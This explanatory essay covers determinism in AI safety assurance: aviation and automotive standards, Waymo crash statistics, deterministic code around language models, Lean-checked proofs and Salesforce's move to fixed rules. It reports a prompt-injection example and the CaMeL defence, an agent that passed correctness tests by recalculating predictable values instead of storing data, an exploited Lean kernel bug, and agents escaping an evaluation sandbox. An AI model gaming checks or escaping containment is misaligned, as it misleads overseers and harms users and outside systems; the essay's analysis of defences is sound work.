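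The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Developers can test and approve a fixed version before installing it, whereas evidence about a changing system soon goes out of date. This is a good reason to fix the weights, but a model with fixed weights can still give different outputs for the same input, as language models can.

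A committee of European and American engineers, formed in 2019, has been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements ISO 26262. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, choose data that represent conditions on the road, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification treats some error as unavoidable and does not require repeatable outputs for safety.

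ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which covers AI in safety systems generally, is a technical report and so imposes no requirements. It classifies AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can cover them, additional methods could fill the gaps, or no known method is enough. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lives. This means consistent levels of performance, not identical answers. A detector that missed a different 0.1 percent of pedestrians each month could be consistent, but one whose miss rate rose from 0.1 to 2 percent after an update would not be. The article also suggests using backup or fail-safe plans to make systems robust,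 which fits Simplex well.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws, but regulators must take its requirements into account when they write new rules for them. To do this for aviation, EASA published proposed specifications in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI, which includes language models, for later. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that work with little human intervention.

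The existing documents therefore call for limits on running time, control over changes to the model, and evidence of performance. The popular claim about aviation is a fair description of how most flight software works and what is easiest to get approved, but not of what the rules require.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide another kind of evidence, because they have now covered enough miles for people to count their crashes. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Both columns count every crash, regardless of who caused it:

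| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row implies about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Three is a small number, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95 percent interval around a count of three extends only to about nine.

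Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent. Other drivers were probably at fault in many of the rear-end crashes. An independent study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often.

That study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The difference ranged from 76 percent fewer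 crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

Both comparisons involve judgment about unreported crashes. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from police records and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Researchers at IIHS read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and kept the 22 percent that they decided a person would have reported.

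Waymo also publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) criticizes the lack of a common standard for judging the companies' safety claims.

The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars, so a self-driving car could beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Waymo says there isn't enough public data on how far sober or professional drivers travel to compare its cars with them. It cites a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles. Its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars, so having newer vehicles explains little of the difference.

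The group Impact NYC compared Waymo with professional drivers. Miller (2026) quotes its finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller rejects the conclusion. One reason for caution is that Waymo has no passenger service in New York, so any such comparison has to compare its crashes in other cities with the taxis' crashes in New York, which makes it hard to separate differences between drivers from differences between streets.

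Deaths are still too rare to compare driverless cars with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation uses the same 3/*p* rule that applies to failure-free software tests. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance. Schneier cites the paper in *AI vs. Human Drivers* for its argument that people would need other ways to judge safety.

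Waymo has now driven almost that far, and at least one crash involving its cars has been fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed somebody in another car. At RAND's rate, there would be about three deaths over Waymo's total distance, too few to support a conclusion either way. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says a billion miles will be necessary. He adds that most of the miles so far come from places with good driving conditions. Waymo's own comparison includes little or no snow.

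Another problem is that Waymo combines results from many versions of its software. Koopman told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that a big change to software can introduce new problems. The same article reports that Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta have repeatedly driven past school buses that had their stop signs extended while children were getting off. If nobody gets hurt, such incidents do not appear in the crash rates, even though a flaw in the shared software could affect every car in the fleet.

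Waymo can't rely on crash counts to approve an update. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so Waymo could soon show that a new version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. About 14 million miles without one would be enough at 95 percent confidence. But Waymo's existing rate is about one serious crash per 90 million miles. If an update doubled that rate to one per 45 million miles, the increase could go unnoticed for a very long time. Waymo therefore assesses each new version before release, using a written safety case that combines test results with an analysis of the hazards.

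## Deterministic code around language models

A car's monitor can guarantee a safe stop because engineers can define a collision and calculate a braking distance. Deterministic code around a language model needs equally definite rules to enforce. Such rules are easy to write for some parts of a refund, but nobody knows how to write them for the rest.

Suppose a customer of the airline has two bookings, a $240 flight to Rome that leaves in 30 hours and a $420 flight to Oslo next month. The customer emails to cancel the Rome flight and mentions that the Oslo trip is still on. Under the 24-hour policy, the airline should refund $240.

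### Output grammars

An output grammar is a set of rules for the form of a model's answer. The airline's grammar might require the word "approve" or "deny", then a booking number and an amount in dollars. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens to add up to 1. If the model finishes its answer before reaching the token limit, the answer will have the right form at any temperature, so the payment program never receives a sentence where it expects a number.

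The answer may still be to approve a refund of $420 for Oslo, which has exactly the same form as the correct one.

A grammar can also create errors. Suppose the model cannot tell which flight the customer means. It gives a probability of 0.5 to "Which" (the start of a question), 0.3 to "approve" and 0.2 to "deny". The grammar rules out "Which", and rescaling the other two gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the model guesses a decision instead of asking. The airline can prevent this by adding "ask the customer" to the permitted decisions, but only if it anticipates the problem.

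### Permission checks

A permission check restricts an agent's actions. When an airline's agent instructs the payment system to issue a refund, ordinary code looks up the booking. It blocks the refund unless the customer owns the booking, paid at least the amount requested, has not already had a refund and cancelled at least 24 hours before departure. The code takes these facts from the airline's own records, so nothing the model writes can change them. It might also cap each refund at $500.

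A refund for Oslo passes all of these checks, because the customer owns that booking, paid $420 for it and would be cancelling weeks ahead. But the customer wants to keep that trip and meant to cancel another, which would stay booked. To catch the mistake, the code would have to identify which trip the email was about, and the airline is using a model because ordinary code can't do that.

Checks on payments also miss refunds that the agent wrongly refuses. If the model replies to the customer that the Rome ticket is not refundable, it sends no instruction to the payment system, so the code has nothing to check. The airline would need a second rule for reviewing refusals.

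Companies may not discover that a check is missing until they need it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that processes its first four-figure refund before anyone realises that large refunds need human approval.

### Fixed workflows

In a fixed workflow, code determines the order of the steps and uses the model for only some of them. The airline's might look like this:

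1. The model classifies the email as a cancellation.
2. Code retrieves the customer's bookings.
3. The model picks the booking that the email refers to.
4. Code shows that booking to the customer and waits for confirmation.
5. Code applies the 24-hour rule and pays the refund.
6. The model writes a reply.

The confirmation in step 4 would probably catch the Oslo mistake, because the customer would see the wrong city. An agent with a written instruction to confirm every refund might occasionally skip that step, but the model can't skip it here.

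The model can still make mistakes in its own steps. If it classifies the email as a request to change flights, the refund workflow never starts. It may also promise $420 in the reply after the code has paid $240. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot wrongly said he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline in the example could use a standard reply and let code fill in the amount, though a customer with a complicated problem would find a standard reply less helpful.

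### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

A language model receives its instructions and data as a single stream of text, so a sentence in an email can act as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a clerk might ask an AI assistant to refund the flight mentioned in a customer's email, but someone with access to the customer's mailbox may have added a line telling the assistant to send the money to a different bank account.

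Google DeepMind's CaMeL is a defence against such attacks. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the trusted request, here the clerk's, and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads the email but cannot use any tools. An interpreter made of ordinary code then runs the program.

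For the refund, the program might get the destination from the second model, look up the matching booking and pay the card on file. The planted line reaches only the second model, which can only fill in the destination, so the line cannot add a step to the program.

Even with two models, the planted line could supply the attacker's account number if the program takes that number from the email. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and with who may read it. It applies security policies to these labels before each use of a tool, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes. A policy allowing refunds only to accounts from the booking system would block the payment.

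The planted line can still change the destination from Rome to Oslo. The airline has to accept a destination from the email, because the customer names it there, so the policy allows the change. CaMeL also doesn't prevent the second model from misreading the email without an attack.

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as handling email and making bank payments, with hostile instructions hidden in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it was substantially more secure than several simpler defences. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues, who developed CaMeL, reported that it completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The protected system therefore completed about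 one-twelfth fewer tasks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this drawback will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Those improvements should help when the first model writes a faulty program, but they won't help much with a request such as "do whatever the customer's travel agent asks for in the attached letter", because the first model has to write the program without seeing the letter.

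### Programs that run without the model

The strictest arrangement uses the model only to write the program, not to handle customers' requests. The airline has a model write the refund program once, and its programmers read, test and save the code. Customers then choose Rome from a list on a web page, and the saved program handles the refund. Randomness may have affected how the model wrote the program, but every customer uses the same program.

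A fault in deterministic code also affects every case that triggers it. Suppose a flight leaves London at noon on June 2, and a customer in New York cancels at 9 a.m. on June 1. It is then 2 p.m. in London, so the customer has cancelled 22 hours ahead, too late for a refund. A program that ignores time zones would calculate 27 hours and issue the refund, and would do the same for every customer in that position until somebody noticed.

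Developers can sometimes prove that a saved program has a particular property. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the AI proved that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level.

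This is a much stronger guarantee than any number of tests could give, but it covers only that property. A compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. It does not guarantee that the files get smaller or that the program is fast.

AI can also help find properties worth proving. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents, with almost no human work, wrote specifications for three existing programs, proved more than 1,200 theorems about them and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. But somebody still has to decide whether the agents chose the right properties.

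### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proof is the best case for putting a deterministic checker around a probabilistic component. A proof in Lean is code that spells out every logical step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explain that a small program called the kernel checks these steps, and that users have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. This suits AI because a model can try anything, and a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power.

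Unlike majority voting, checking each output works even if the model is wrong almost every time. If a model finds a valid proof in 1 percent of independent attempts, it has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one in 459 attempts, and a perfect checker will reject all the invalid proofs.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, a 129-page one, in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a version for the proof checker Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says in its technical report that people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no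 Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

The agents were unreliable. In the early attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which. The failed attempts still supplied about 7 percent of the substantive lines in the final proof. Their valid parts could be reused because the kernel checks each theorem the same way regardless of which attempt produced it.

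Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to do similar work. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports compiling the code and verifying it with a separate tool. He adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing from it about Fermat's Last Theorem, which they already believed, but a great deal about what AI can now do.

The next month, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of every finite group. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, completed the computer-checked proof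 in 24 days, with 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The work also exposed mistakes in the published proof, as a fixed checker that examines every step caught problems that human readers had missed. Most were minor, but 34 were noteworthy. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they had to work around a problem in the published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

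### Why people still have to read the statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

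That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement if the kernel is sound. A statement that is true but too easy would be more dangerous. If somebody mistakenly required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean would accept a one-line proof, since no such number exists.

A mathematician can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Buzzard estimates that its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Many of these define the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to none of the classification's infinite families. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

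Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That reasoning holds for many mistakes. If a faulty definition left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the claim that every finite simple group is on it would be false, and the agents could not have proved it. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the claim would still be true and perhaps easier to prove.

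A proof can also be correct but establish less than readers expect. OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena reports that the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code covers only one corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

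The refund program has the same problem. A proof might show that it pays exactly when a customer cancels at least 24 hours before departure. But if the airline forgot to include flights that it cancels, customers on those flights would get no refund. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between what people want and what they wrote down the requirement gap. The proof might also assume that the departure time in the database is correct, which is false if a flight is delayed and staff have not yet entered the delay. They call this difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones the model gap. They argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed, because people often discover what they want only when they see something they dislike.

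### Searching against a faulty checker

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account. A researcher had used AI to help produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, by exploiting a fault in the kernel. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report of it. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a separately written checker did not have this fault, though it had recently had a different one.

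Such faults matter more when a model makes a great many attempts. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in 1,000. After 100,000 attempts, the results depend heavily on how often the model is right:

| Model is right | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
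| 1 time in 100 | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

A check that is good enough for a competent model can therefore be nearly useless when the model can almost never solve the problems it is given. The calculation also assumes that the model gets no feedback from the checker. An agent that is told why each attempt was rejected may find a weakness in the checker much sooner.

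Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent made the program six times as fast, and the new version passed every correctness test. But the test values were predictable, and the new version recalculated them instead of storing them. Nobody had written down the requirement that the program store its users' data.

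The safest response is to keep the checker small, have people examine it closely and use a second, separately written checker. Buzzard took a further precaution with Anthropic's proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had an agent find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned. He concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely.

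### What fixed checks cover

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers a way to measure how much a check adds when models both write software and look for faults in it. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the first model introduces a fault in task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses it. If the checker's misses do not depend on the writer's mistakes within any one task, the probability that a fault gets through is

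average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss faults on the same tasks where the writer tends to make them. To measure this, testers can compare how often the checker misses the writer's faults with how often it misses faults planted by someone else. Suppose a model reviewing refund code misses 20 percent of planted faults but 60 percent of the faults made by the similar model that wrote the code. Three times as many of the writer's faults then get through as testers would estimate from the planted faults alone.

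Ghanem argues that fixed checks can avoid this dependence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. A program that looks for comparisons between different time zones will find them regardless of which model wrote the code. It will not detect that somebody typed 42 hours instead of 24. Comparing the code with the written policy would catch that mistake, unless the policy contained the same mistake.

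These checks can still support a lot of automation. Ghanem cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which automated systems had to find and repair security flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and produced accepted repairs for 68 percent of those. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about.

### Salesforce's move towards fixed rules

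In late 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives had lost some trust in language models and were telling customers that Agentforce, the company's agent product, sometimes worked better when it relied less on the models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. Salesforce also had trouble with "drift", in which an agent loses track of its task after a user asks a distracting question.

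Only the first of these reasons is about determinism, since a perfectly repeatable model could still ignore instructions or drift.

Salesforce denied that it was retreating. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the aim was more control, with models handling the conversation and identifying what customers want while fixed rules carry out the business process. Thattai said that "90% consistency is not okay" in industries such as finance and healthcare. Morgan is sympathetic to this account but points out why people believed Salesforce was retreating. Its chief executive had put its agents' accuracy at about 93 percent, which would mean about 700 mistakes a day for an airline with 10,000 daily requests.

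The two accounts are compatible. Salesforce gave models less responsibility for carrying out procedures and still uses them for conversation. It has a commercial interest in describing the change as progress, because it sells both the agents and the tools that control them. The Decoder reported that Agentforce was on course for more than $500 million in annual sales.

Salesforce has since built its sales pitch around combining deterministic code with language models. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes Agent Graph, which sets out the paths an agent may follow, and Agent Script, which adds fixed rules to its behaviour. The company compares today's agents to interns who need a script, and expects to loosen the rules as it gathers evidence about how the agents perform.

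The same essay contains a good argument against strict rules. One of Salesforce's service agents had been recommending competitors' software to customers, so the company told it never to mention another company's product. The agent then could not help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce solved this problem by relying more on the model's judgment. It dropped the rule and told the agent to act in the customer's best interest while remembering that it worked for Salesforce.

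### Deterministic environments

Some researchers want to make an agent's environment more predictable. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that websites built for people make agents fail. Search results change order, prices vary by user, and pages load at different speeds. A person shopping for a flight can cope with this, but an agent may have to complete many such steps in a row. If six independent steps each work 90 percent of the time, all six work only 53 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, the figure falls to 26 percent.

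They call the success rate of each step "determinism", but they define it as the chance that the environment's response is correct. They note that a website that always returned the same wrong price would score zero, while one whose answers varied could score highly if they were right. Their calculation therefore supports the case for accurate data more than for repeatable data. It also leaves out retries, which would let some failed steps succeed. Both work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces, and they argue that commercial supply platforms are especially suitable environments for AI.

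### Objections to wrappers

Many tasks have no rule that separates right answers from wrong ones. A customer who misses a flight because of a funeral may ask for a refund that the policy does not require, and the airline may want to grant some of these requests. O'Neill would use the model only to interpret the email and leave the decision to code. That works for the 24-hour rule, but deciding which of these refunds to grant requires judgment.

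Code can at least limit the damage, but the limit may be too high to help much. With a cap of $500 per refund, 100 wrong payments a day could still cost the airline $50,000 a day. A daily limit on the total would help more, though it might block honest claims when a storm closes an airport.

Another objection is that strict rules bring back the brittleness that language models were supposed to remove. People bought these systems because customers do not write in the form a program expects, so a wrapper that rejects every unusual email gives up much of the benefit. Defenders of strict rules would send those emails to staff instead, which is usually the right answer but adds work. If the rules pass 10 percent of 10,000 daily emails to clerks, and each takes five minutes, the airline needs more than 80 hours of work a day, or about ten full-time clerks.

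Wrappers also contain faults, as the time-zone mistake and the error in Lean's kernel show. Krentsel and colleagues mention that in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and compromised outside systems. Defenders reply that a small piece of fixed code is much easier to inspect than a model, and that a programmer who finds a fault in it can repair it permanently. This reply is strong for a checker as small as Lean's kernel, but weaker for a business workflow with hundreds of rules that different people have added over the years.

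### When a probabilistic check or a person is better

A check that makes mistakes is sometimes more useful than deterministic code, although the fifth step of the argument gives deterministic code the final decision. Suppose the airline's model gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and fixed rules catch 20 of those. A second model might catch 70 but also wrongly flag 2 percent of the 9,900 correct decisions, or 198. Clerks would then have to review 268 cases to find 70 mistakes. If each mistake costs the airline much more than a few minutes of a clerk's time, the second model is the better check, and the airline can use it alongside the rules. The airline would first have to measure how many mistakes the second model catches on the airline's own emails, because models often make the same mistakes.

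Fixed rules have a clearer advantage against attackers. If a model stops 99 percent of planted instructions, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will probably get at least one through. CaMeL's policy about bank accounts would stop all 100 by applying the same rule to each, as long as the interpreter and its labels were correct.

Human approval makes more sense for decisions that are rare, expensive or hard to undo. Ghanem proposes five things to consider: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how quickly somebody has to act, how easily a machine can check the result, and whether attackers are likely to interfere. A mistaken $240 payment raises little concern on most of these. Cancelling a group booking on a full flight is harder to reverse, because the airline may resell the seats within minutes.

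InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* describes a design for banks that report possible money laundering to the authorities. AI drafts the reports, and the bank combines fixed checks with evaluation judges and human review. A fixed check can confirm that a report is complete. It is harder to write a rule for whether a pattern of payments looks suspicious, and someone has to be accountable for that decision.

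Human approval is much less useful if the person simply goes along with the model. Ghanem notes that someone who reads the model's answer before forming an opinion no longer provides an independent check. The airline's clerk should therefore read the customer's email and choose between Rome and Oslo before seeing which booking the model picked.
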